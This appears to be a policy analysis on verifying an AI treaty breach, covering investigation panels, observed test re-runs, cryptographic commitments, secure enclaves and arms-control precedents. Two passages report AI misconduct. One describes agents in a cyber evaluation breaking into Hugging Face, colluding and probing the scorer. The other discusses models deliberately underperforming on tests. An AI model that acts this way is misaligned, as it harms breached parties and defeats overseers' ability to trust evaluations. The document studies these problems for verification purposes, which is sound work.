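In 2010 South Korea chose its own panel, and the panel's composition gave other governments an easy reason to discount the result. On 26 March an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. The government formed a joint investigation group of Korean civilian and military experts, with support teams from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Sweden. On 20 May the group announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and displayed torpedo parts that a trawler had dredged up near the wreck.

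Sweden was the only one of the four foreign countries outside a military alliance with the United States. Its team was also the most cautious, and endorsed only the findings relevant to its own part in the work. Sweden was not in the separate group that helped attribute the torpedo to North Korea.

North Korea denied responsibility and demanded to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence. South Korea refused and said the commission that oversees the Korean armistice should handle the matter. The refusal was understandable, since the inspectors would have come from North Korea's top military body. But it meant that North Korea never had to explain the torpedo parts in front of people who could examine them.

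Russia sent its own naval experts but never published their findings. China did not endorse the investigation's conclusion. On 9 July the Security Council issued a statement condemning the attack. The Council expressed deep concern about the investigators' findings and noted North Korea's denial, but did not say who was responsible.

Russian and Chinese scientists had signed the VX report, but their governments still questioned the case against Iraq. Including experts from sceptical countries therefore did not guarantee those countries' support, but it made their position harder to defend, because they could not claim that only Iraq's enemies had seen the data. They could make nearly the same claim about the Cheonan investigation. An AI panel drawn from the accuser's allies would have the same weakness as the joint UK-US assessment of Kimi K3.

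### Choosing the members

When states set up an arbitration panel, each side commonly names one arbitrator, and those two pick a chair. In an AI dispute, this would guarantee the accused state a panel member of its choice, which Iraq and North Korea lacked. But the two nominees may vote for the governments that named them, leaving the chair to decide alone. They may also fail to agree on a chair, so the agreement would need to name someone to appoint one if they haven't within, say, 14 days.

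A strike list avoids some of these problems. A neutral official proposes 13 names, and each side may cross out four without giving reasons. At least five people remain, so neither side can block the panel, and both have removed the candidates they most distrust. The two sides will then argue over who writes the list. If nine of the 13 names come from the accuser's allies, four strikes will not help the accused state much.

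As with cleared experts, the parties could agree on a standing roster of perhaps 40 people before any accusation. They could vet the experts and test them every year, as the OPCW tests its laboratories. But AI skills go out of date quickly, and many of the best evaluators work for AI companies or for governments that are likely to be parties. The parties would have to replace people who changed jobs.

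The best way to choose the panel is probably a roster from which each side can strike names, since this gives both sides some control without letting either choose the judges. Security vetting would still be an obstacle, because the US rules that would exclude most cleared experts from an accused state would also restrict panel members from third countries. An accusing state that signed the agreement would have to change such rules or leave its most sensitive evidence out of its case.

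### What full access would include

UNSCOM's experts had access to all the information in its possession, but not to whatever the supporting governments had kept back. An AI agreement would need to define the file more precisely. For the invented case, with its 116 passes on 200 private tasks, the panel would need:

- all 200 tasks and their solutions, along with any tasks the testers wrote and then dropped, which could show whether they had kept the easy ones;
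- every transcript, including the 84 failures and any runs the testers discarded;
- the scaffold and the grading software in working order, so that the panel can run the grader again;
- the model file that the testers used;
- private interviews with the people who ran the test, without a superior there to answer for them as al-Sa'adi did in Baghdad.

The accusing state may be most reluctant to explain how it obtained a closed model. The panel could avoid asking by getting a digital fingerprint of the model from the accused state and comparing it with that of the tested file. A match would show that the testers had the right model without revealing how they got it. A mismatch would be less conclusive, because the accused state could have submitted the fingerprint of a different version.

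With this access, the panel could count the false passes instead of estimating them from a sample of 20, but the accusing state might then have to retire the whole test.

The accused state also needs a chance to answer. Like the VX experts, the panel could have the power to decide during the proceedings which further details to show that state. For example, if the panel suspects that the model found a solution online, it could give the accused state the web address and the time of the visit and ask for that state's own logs. The accusing state should be able to object, but the panel should decide, because otherwise the accuser would again control what the accused state could answer.

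### Disagreement and the form of the report

A panel can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about individual transcripts. Suppose five members read the 116 passes, agree that nine are false, and split three to two on another five. The score is 53.5% if those five passes count as valid and 51% if they do not. Both scores are above the 50% limit, although the limit would be within the margin of error of each.

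Now suppose they agree on 14 false passes and split on five. The score is either 51% or 48.5%, depending on those five transcripts. The panel should report this and identify the transcripts by number. The accusing state might be willing to show five tasks to more experts, or even publish them, though it would never release 200.

The VX report shows the problem with vague drafting. An AI panel should have to answer the question in the agreement by choosing "breach shown", "breach not shown" or "the evidence does not allow a conclusion". Without the third option, unsure members might accept an ambiguous sentence to reach consensus. Each member should sign the answer or publish a dissent.

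The public report could then give the number of errors of each type, the votes on disputed transcripts, the corrected score with its margin of error, and a list of anything the accusing state had withheld. Details that expose the tasks would go in a secret annex. The accusing state could check the public text for secrets within a fixed time but could not alter the findings. The accused state should have several weeks to reply to the draft, and the panel should publish that reply, as the Dutch investigators did with Russia's comments on MH17.

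### More members, more leaks

Each extra member makes the panel look more representative but also adds another person who could leak the secrets. If each of *n* members independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 2% as an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate for a panel like this.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak |
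|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 21, as at the VX meeting | 35% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a spy agency that recruits one member may try to recruit others, and a single break-in could expose everyone's notes. Interpreters and technicians would also count as members for this purpose.

A large panel can lower the risk by dividing the work. Fifteen members could form five groups of three, with each group reading 40 of the 200 tasks. The chance that someone leaks would still be 26%, but one leaker could reveal only a fifth of the test, and the chance that any given task gets out would be 6%. But most members would then sign a verdict based largely on transcripts they had not read.

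Keeping the panel small would not prevent leaks from outside it. In June 1998 The Washington Post published the US laboratory's confidential VX findings before Butler had briefed the Council. According to Global Policy Forum, the newspaper had obtained the report from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein.

### Who could do this work now?

Outside investigators have already examined one serious AI incident in detail. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident alongside OpenAI's own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that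 about 700 had joined the attack. METR also judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

METR could hardly have reached those findings without detailed internal records, so the investigation suggests that outsiders can study a large amount of sensitive AI evidence and publish useful conclusions within weeks. But OpenAI held the records and presumably decided who could read them and on what terms. That may be acceptable when a company opens its own files after an accident. An accused state would be much less likely to trust investigators its accuser had picked.

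The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution gives them no power to demand secret test results, examine a particular state's model or rule on a breach. Some of them might be good candidates for a roster, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to create the investigating panel themselves and give it a right to the evidence.

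## What would an observed re-run of the test prove?

A panel can judge only the records that the accusing state gives it. If that state invented some of them, or picked easy tasks for its first test, even a careful panel might not notice. Repeating the test in front of observers produces new records that are much harder to fake. But if the test itself is faulty, repeating it can produce the same wrong result.

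### What the observers could watch

Without seeing the tasks, observers could check that the testers load the right model, run the agreed number of tasks and count every result. The screen would show only "task 83: pass". This would reveal almost nothing about the test but would make it hard for anyone to swap a file or drop an inconvenient run. However, the observers could not tell whether task 83 was fair or whether the pass was valid.

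If the accused state's observers also watched the tasks, they could see the model crash a server and could object on the spot. But they would need the same vetting as cleared experts, and watching a full 200-task re-run would use up all 200 tasks, since the observers would have seen them.

The states must also decide whose computers to use. With an open-weight model, the accusing state can host the re-run. With a closed model, whichever state hosts could copy the other's secrets, and an accused state that hosts could also tamper with the model's answers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US programme from July 2026 in which developers voluntarily submit models for NIST to test on hidden data, but a rival government would probably not submit its best model on those terms. A third country could host, but it would have to protect each state's secrets from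 the other and from its own spies.

### A protocol for the re-run

No government has agreed to the protocol below, which combines standard cryptographic methods with ideas from weapons inspections. In the invented case from earlier, the accusing state has 1,000 private tasks. It used 200 of them in the first test and will draw 200 new ones from the remaining 800 for the re-run.

Both states first fix their files with cryptographic commitments. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. Each state publishes the string for its copy of the model, so anyone can check that the copies match.

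The accusing state hashes each of the 1,000 tasks together with a long random number, so that nobody can guess a task's text and confirm the guess by hashing it. It then hashes the resulting strings in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until it has a single string to publish, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove later that task 83 was in the pool, the state can reveal that task, its random number and about ten other strings (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and keep the other 999 tasks secret. It should publish the final string before its first test, because otherwise it could fill the rest of the pool with easy tasks once it knew what the model was good at.

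Next, the two states jointly draw the 200 tasks at random. Each picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the numbers are 731 and 402, the states add them and keep the last three digits, 133, which an agreed program uses to pick the tasks. (A real draw would use much longer numbers.) The result is random as long as at least one state picks its number at random.

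The last state to reveal its number can work out the result and walk out if it's unfavorable. The accusing state knows which tasks are hard, so it should reveal first. The accused state has much less reason to walk out, since it can't tell from the task numbers which tasks are hard.

The test should run on computers with no network connection. The host could supply ten identical machines, and the observers could choose one at random for the test and another to take apart. Before using any private task, the testers should run some public ones and compare the score with a published result, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's model. If the scores don't match, they can fix the setup without wasting private tasks.

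The machine logs every command, reply and grade, including those from runs that fail for technical reasons. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can delete a run without breaking every later link. The observers write down the latest hash each evening.

The states also need to agree in advance on the grading program, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the score that would confirm a breach. They should decide how to handle doubtful passes. For example, the program could set aside every pass in which the target server crashed, so that a cleared expert or a panel can read the transcript.

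Finally, someone has to keep the records. Each state could take an encrypted copy, with the key split among the two states and a neutral body so that any two of them could open the files. Neither state could then block a review by refusing to cooperate.

### How often luck would decide the result

Suppose the model really can solve 58% of the tasks in the forbidden class. In a re-run with 200 fresh tasks, it would solve 116 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 7. It would solve fewer than the limit of 100 only about 1% of the time.

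A model just inside the limit is more likely to reach it by chance. If its true rate is 48%, it would reach 100 passes about 31% of the time. With 800 tasks, it would reach 50% about 14% of the time. Running four times as many tasks only halves the typical error in the score.

The states could demand a clearer result by confirming a breach only if the whole 95% interval is at or above 50%. That would take at least 114 passes out of 200, or 428 out of 800.

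| Tasks | Passes needed | Chance of confirming a breach if the true rate is 58% | Chance if the true rate is 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 99% | 31% |
| 800 | 400 | Over 99% | 14% |
| 200 | 114 | 64% | Under 1% |
| 800 | 428 | Over 99% | About 0.1% |

The stricter rule rarely finds against an innocent model, but with 200 tasks it would fail to confirm a real breach at 58% more than a third of the time. With 800 tasks both errors nearly disappear, but the re-run uses every task left in the pool. If a specialist needs two working days to write and check each task, replacing all 800 would take 1,600 working days, compared with 400 for a 200-task re-run.

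The states could save tasks by running 200 first and using the other 600 only if the result is unclear. A model with a true rate of 58% would need the extra tasks about 36% of the time. The states would have to set the pass marks for both stages in advance, because checking the score twice makes a wrong verdict by luck more likely. The accusing state might also be able to reuse the tasks if the observers saw only the procedure, which is a good reason to start with that kind of observation.

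Luck was already an unlikely explanation for the accusing state's 58%, though, because a model with a true pass rate of 48% would pass 116 or more of 200 random tasks only about 0.3% of the time. The re-run is more useful for detecting invented records or hand-picked tasks. If the accusing state had chosen the 200 easiest tasks for its first test, the score would probably drop when the tasks were drawn at random.

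### When a repeated score is still wrong

Suppose the grader counts crashed servers as successes, which adds 8.5 points to the score, equivalent to 17 false passes in 200. A model whose true rate is 49.5% is within the limit, but it would score about 58% in both the first test and the re-run, which would put it over the limit 99% of the time. The observers could follow every step of the protocol and still confirm a breach that never happened.

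A re-run also cannot show that the tasks measure the forbidden capability. If the agreement covers attacks on defended networks and the tasks use undefended ones, a second score has the same weakness as the first. AI evaluations generally have this problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saying it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. To check what the test measures, somebody still has to read the tasks and at least a sample of the passing attempts.

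A drop in the score is hard to interpret too. Suppose the re-run gives 41%, the figure the accused state has claimed all along. The first test may have been wrong, or the accused state may have supplied a weakened version of its model. Comparing hashes would expose a changed file, and the accusing state could avoid the problem by running the copy it originally tested.

Hashes do not help if the same model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists models that intentionally underperform in evaluations among the problems auditors face. A developer that knew the treaty's standard software could train its model to do badly whenever that software appeared. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping the prompts and tools as close as possible to those in the first test, and by not mentioning an inspection in the instructions.

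A high score is much harder to fake than a low one, because the model has to solve fresh tasks in front of observers. Leaked solutions or a faulty grader could still produce a high score, but otherwise a model can't get one without the ability to solve the tasks. A repeated 58% should therefore be treated as stronger evidence than a drop to 41%.

### Wen Tong's second sample

Sport has an established version of the observed re-run. Testers divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, called the A and B samples. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample, and can attend or send a representative.

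The Chinese judoka Wen Tong won a world title in Rotterdam in August 2009, and her A sample then tested positive for clenbuterol, a banned drug. In November the International Judo Federation had her B sample tested without telling her. It was also positive, and the federation suspended her for two years.

In *Wen Tong v. International Judo Federation* (2011), the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled Wen's suspension and restored her medal. The arbitrators held that an athlete has a fundamental right to attend the analysis of the B sample, whoever requests it, even when attending is unlikely to affect the result. They therefore had to disregard the B sample, which left no proof of doping under the federation's rules. The federation could have relied on the A sample alone if Wen had validly waived the B analysis and the federation had not opened the B sample.

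During the arbitration, the federation offered to test the B sample again. Wen refused, and the arbitrators did not hold this against her, because somebody had broken the seal long before, in her absence. They stressed that they were not exonerating her, and had decided only that the federation could not show it had followed its own rules.

An AI agreement should copy the right to be notified and to attend, but probably not the remedy of annulment. Annulling a suspension puts one athlete back in competition, whereas annulling a finding could leave a dangerous model in use because an official failed to notify the accused state. The agreement could require a new run instead. Re-testing is easier with a model than with a urine sample, because testing doesn't use up an exact copy of the model file and a hash shows whether anyone has altered it.

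Wen's case also shows how little a repeated result can explain. A second analysis could confirm that the drug was in her urine, but not how it got there. She blamed meat she had eaten at barbecues, in a letter that she said Chinese judo officials had guided her to write.

By her account, the same officials later dictated a statement withdrawing her request for the B analysis. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its government gave up the re-run to end a dispute quickly. The agreement should therefore specify whether the developer has any say in that decision.

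### Observers in arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the accusing state send an observer to a challenge inspection, though the inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing or inspected state. The observer may stay in touch with their embassy throughout and enter the site as far as the inspected state allows. The observer can make recommendations, which the team may ignore, but the team must keep the observer informed of its findings.

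Under the Convention's main text, the inspected state should normally accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which has never entered into force, has nearly the same rule for its on-site inspections. The OPCW appears never to have carried out a challenge inspection, so there is little evidence of how well such observers would work.

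The roles would be reversed in an AI re-run, because the accused state would be watching its accuser. The observer's right to advise without taking control would still work well. If the testers discarded a run, the observer could object, and the official in charge would have to record the objection. Constant contact with the embassy would be acceptable for an observer who saw only the procedure, but one who read the tasks could use it to pass them on.

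Russia's display of its 9M729 cruise missile shows why both sides need to agree on the design of a demonstration. The United States said the missile broke the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. On 23 January 2019 Russia's defence ministry showed a launcher and the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow, and said the missile's range was 480 km. US and allied officials declined to attend.

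American officials rightly objected that a stationary display could not show how far the missile could fly. Even a 480 km flight would have proved little, since a missile can fly less far than its fuel allows. The accused state's 41% has the same weakness, because a model can solve fewer tasks than it is able to. But by staying away from the display, the United States and its allies let Russia claim that they were avoiding the evidence. Refusing to attend would have been harder to defend if the two sides had agreed on a suitable test beforehand.

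### Running secret tests on a secret model

With a closed model, an ordinary re-run requires one state to trust the other with a secret. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read, could reduce this problem. Each state would send its encrypted files into the enclave, which would run the test and release only the agreed result.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a small pilot from 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from UK AISI and the AI company Anthropic to run GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took about 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the code.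 All the material was public, so the pilot tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the enclave works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
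2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. Each party sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. It also compares the hashes with those of software it has read and built for itself.
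5. If everything matches, both parties upload their files. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code.

OpenMined's software also lets the model owner hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows without reading the hidden code that it cannot leak the test.

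The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a US research institute, tested it on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it on its own private set of prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

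Trask and colleagues give no size for the model, but it ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such chips, and running an enclave across many computers is still future work. The reported slowdown of less than 5% comes from an earlier NVIDIA publication, so the pilot does not show how much an enclave would slow a large test.

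Schnabl and colleagues did measure costs, but on less suitable hardware. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that used ordinary processors, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on ordinary processors without the enclave.

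Speed would be a bigger problem than money. Suppose each task in the invented case needs a million tokens, for a total of 200 million. One machine running at the enclave's measured rate of 1.84 tokens per second would take about three and a half years and cost only about $11,600. The graphics chip, which produced 202 tokens per second, would finish in under 12 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the extra cost to about five times.

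They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. Compression caused only part of that gap. Still, a similar loss in the invented case would reduce a 58% score to 50.5%, almost exactly the limit, so a treaty re-run should use the full model.

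Companies are already adapting enclaves for everyday use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models inside them and a similar design from Anthropic. But for a cyber test, the enclave would have to contain the tools and target servers as well as the model, and a simulated corporate network could require many machines. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, recommend the method for sensitive cybersecurity tests, but their pilot used written prompts.

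An enclave also does not make the grading fair. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses, which Google could not read. In a dispute between states, the same arrangement would leave the accused state unable to check for false passes. It would still need a cleared expert or a panel to read the transcripts.

### Proofs that do not depend on chips

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show, without special hardware, that a test ran correctly. The tester turns the model's calculations into a very large set of equations, then produces a short mathematical proof that a model with a given hash, working on tasks with given hashes, produced the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the tasks.

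The tester needs both the model and the tasks to make the proof, so this method works best with an open-weight model. The accusing state would then already have both and could prove that it did not invent the answers. With a closed model, one state would first have to show its secret to the other or combine the proof with further encryption. The proof would not cover what happened on a target server unless the tester turned the server's behaviour into equations too. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave method, which makes them impractical for long cyber tasks on a large model.

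### Who makes the chips and holds the keys?

The three enclave projects used hardware from the American companies Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon. Anyone who obtained these companies' signing keys could make an ordinary computer appear to be an enclave, then use it to copy both states' files and sign a false result.

Trask and colleagues argue that users are safe if they trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to collude against them. That trust is reasonable for two companies running a commercial test. But China would have to assume that the US government could not persuade or compel those companies to collude, even in a dispute about a dangerous weapon. The United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips.

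In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computers, and ran the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the setup, but a rival government would probably refuse it.

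Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, since a single broken enclave can leak them. Suppose two makers' chips each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 9.75%. An accused state with a valuable closed model might reasonably prefer to use one maker's chips and accept the higher risk of a faked result.

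Physical control of the machine also matters. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of their calculations or tampering with how the computer addresses its memory. A state that hosted the re-run could give the machine to its best intelligence laboratory. It would be safer to keep the machine in a third country, under both states' seals and cameras, and destroy it after the test. The encrypted logs would have to be taken out of the building first, because the states would need them if they disagreed about a pass.

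## Which arrangement would satisfy the accused state and other governments?

Cleared experts, a neutral panel and an observed re-run would each reveal different errors, and the governments that need to be convinced by the result want different things from it.

An accused state that has kept to the agreement wants someone to find the false passes and unfair tasks behind the accuser's 58%, while keeping its own model secret. A state that has broken the agreement wants delay, because it can use the model or train a better one while the argument continues. Both will deny the breach in much the same words. The accused government may not know whether it is guilty, since a developer could have misled it about what the model can do.

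Other governments mostly want to avoid joining sanctions over a false claim. They need an assessment from a source the accuser does not control, and they may accept it even if the assessment is fairly rough.

The procedure that an accused state asks for is weak evidence of whether it is guilty. A guilty state would prefer a re-run with the stricter pass mark of 114 out of 200, because a model that really solves 58% of the tasks would score below that mark more than a third of the time, and the state would avoid an adverse finding. An innocent state would also prefer it, because a model within the limit would almost never reach 114.

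### Comparing the arrangements

The entries in the first table are inferences from how the tests and procedures work, on the assumption that the accused state's model passed 116 of 200 private tasks.

| Arrangement | Errors it can find | Secrets exposed | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts read 20 passes | False passes, leaked solutions and unfair tasks, if common | 20 tasks, to people who then go home to the accused state | The experts, by both governments |
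| Neutral panel reads everything | The same errors, even if rare, and discarded runs, but perhaps not invented records | All 200 tasks, to people from several states | The members and whoever chose them |
| Observed re-run with hidden tasks | Swapped models, dropped runs, invented records, hand-picked tasks | Almost nothing if the model is open-weight; both states' files are at risk if it is closed | The host, and the chip maker if the test uses an enclave |
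| Observed re-run, then a reading of 20 passes from it | Most of the above, if common | 20 tasks, and the same risk with a closed model | The host and the readers |

The second table estimates how each audience would react, and marks whether the entry rests on a case or an inference.

| Arrangement | Innocent accused state | Guilty accused state | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts | Would probably accept experts it had nominated (inference) | Could take part and then attack the result, as Russia did over MH17 (case) | Would have two conflicting accounts if the experts and the accuser disagreed (inference) |
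| Neutral panel | Would probably accept if it could strike names (inference) | Would probably reject the finding, as Iraq did over VX (case) | Would learn the most, but might still follow their existing policies, as over VX (case) |
| Observed re-run | Would probably accept for an open-weight model, and hesitate with a closed one (inference) | Might accept if the pass mark gave it a good chance (inference) | Would believe the score but not necessarily that the test was fair (inference) |
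| Re-run and 20 passes | Would probably accept if it picked the sample and one of the readers (inference) | Would look for a reason to stop the procedure (inference) | Would probably believe a result on which readers from several states agreed (inference) |

The cases are weaker support than they look, partly because none of them involved AI. Nobody has settled whether Iraq's missile warheads held VX, so that case shows only that an accused state can reject a unanimous report.

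The combination in the last row lets a cleared expert read passes from the re-run that observers watched the machine produce, which neither part allows alone. The accusing state could have invented the transcripts from its first test. It would still expose only 20 tasks under the combination.

### How far should an undecided government change its mind?

Suppose that a third party starts out thinking a breach is 50% likely. It believes that the accusing state would allege a breach in 90% of cases where the accused state was guilty and in 60% of cases where it was innocent, because the accuser is hostile and sometimes careless. Out of 200 such cases, half of them guilty, the accuser would make 90 true allegations and 60 false ones. The chance that a given allegation is true is then

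90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

so the accusation should raise the third party's belief only from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose a neutral panel would find a breach in 90% of guilty cases and 20% of innocent ones. Its finding would raise the same 50% to

90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 82%

The panel catches no more violators than the accuser does. It persuades because it makes fewer false findings. Nobody has measured these rates for any real accuser or panel, so a government would have to supply its own, and its answer will depend on them and on its starting belief:

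| Belief in a breach at the start | After the accusation | After a panel finds a breach | After a panel does not find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% | 33% |

The last two columns are based on the panel's answer alone. Counting the accusation as well would raise the 82% to 87%, but only if the panel and the accuser make their mistakes independently. If both read the same faulty transcripts, the panel may be wrong only where the accuser was wrong too, and the accusation then adds nothing to the panel's finding. A panel's finding is therefore stronger evidence if the panel runs the tests again itself than if it reads the accuser's file, even with the same members.

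The table also shows why an accusing state might want a panel that could rule against it. A friend of the accuser who starts by putting the chance of a breach at 80% hardly needs a panel. A sceptic who starts at 20% would rise only to 27% on the accuser's word, but to slightly over 50% if a panel found a breach. If the sceptic thought that the accuser had picked the panel and that it was as unreliable as the accuser, the panel's finding would also leave the sceptic at 27%.

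The value of a re-run depends on how the accuser might have gone wrong. A model with a true pass rate of 58% would have a 64% chance of reaching the stricter mark of 114 passes. If the accuser was unlucky or picked easy tasks, and an innocent model's true rate is 48%, that model would have less than a 1% chance. Reaching the mark should then raise an undecided government's confidence in the accusation from 50% to over 98%. But if a faulty grader raises an innocent model's rate to 58%, it will do so again in the re-run, and the government will learn nothing from the result. A government that thinks these two kinds of error equally likely should move from 50% to about 66%.

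Reading a sample of transcripts helps most to reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose the re-run produces 116 passes, and the readers check 20 of them and find nothing wrong. If 17 of the 116 were false, a sample of 20 would include none of them only about 3% of the time. The government's belief that the model is guilty would rise from 66% to about 98% if it assumes that a guilty model's test has no false passes. If it assumes 10 false passes, which is roughly the error rate in CAISI's old cyber logs, its belief would rise to about 90%. The re-run and 20 transcripts could therefore be more convincing than the panel with rates of 90% and 20%, while exposing a tenth as many tasks. This holds only if the government trusts the readers. The tasks must also belong to the agreement's forbidden class, and that is harder to judge than whether a server crashed.

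### Research on secret evidence

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson consider a government that knows about a violation but stays quiet because revealing what it knows would also reveal how it found out. The government can instead share the evidence with an international organisation that can keep secrets. The organisation then analyses the evidence and acts on it without spreading it widely.

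Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments disclosed to the IAEA and examined the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that governments shared more intelligence once the Agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), extends the argument to trade disputes, war crimes trials and foreign investment.

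The finding on sharing supports a panel with strong security, since an accusing state is more likely to share its files with people who can protect them. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the Agency's handling of intelligence changed in the years after the Cold War, when inspectors were also gaining new powers and several governments had other reasons to give up weapons programmes.

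Neither result shows that an accused state will accept what the organisation decides. Carnegie and Carson warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence, and Iran's complaint about documents it could not keep fits that warning. If a panel protected the accuser's secrets but showed the accused state nothing, it would probably receive plenty of evidence but persuade few sceptics.

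Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states arm instead. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

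Those three cases are very large, and governments refuse inspections for many reasons, so they are not enough to establish how often the trade-off is decisive. But the trade-off applies well to a closed model, because an accused state that hands over its best model to prove its innocence may lose both the model and the lead it gave.

The trade-off may be easier to manage for the accusing state's test tasks than for a site such as an air base, because the state can replace a task that a rival has seen, while the base's location stays known for decades. At two working days per task, replacing 20 tasks would take 40 working days. But tasks written from real operations could reveal lasting secrets, such as which weaknesses a state's cyber agencies know about, so an accuser would do better to leave those tasks out of a treaty test.

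### The American accusation of copying

In 2026 the United States repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models. This is only a partial guide to a compliance dispute, because no treaty forbids such copying and the accusations did not concern a dangerous capability. But the exchange shows what each government publishes and how the other answers.

The copying method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using it to steal American technology for Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had gone public only about two weeks before K3, and joked that Moonshot must have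 trained a frontier model in 15 days. His argument is good against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's answers, but weaker against the claim that it used them in a last round of training, which can take much less time.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the fullest accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They listed which American models each company had used and described "transfer stations", which resell access and hide where requests come from. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and said it had happened "likely with Chinese government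 awareness".

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the agencies gave more detail than earlier American accusations had. The agencies also published warning signs, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, which are summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These signs help an American company search its own logs, but they do not let an outsider check whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers.

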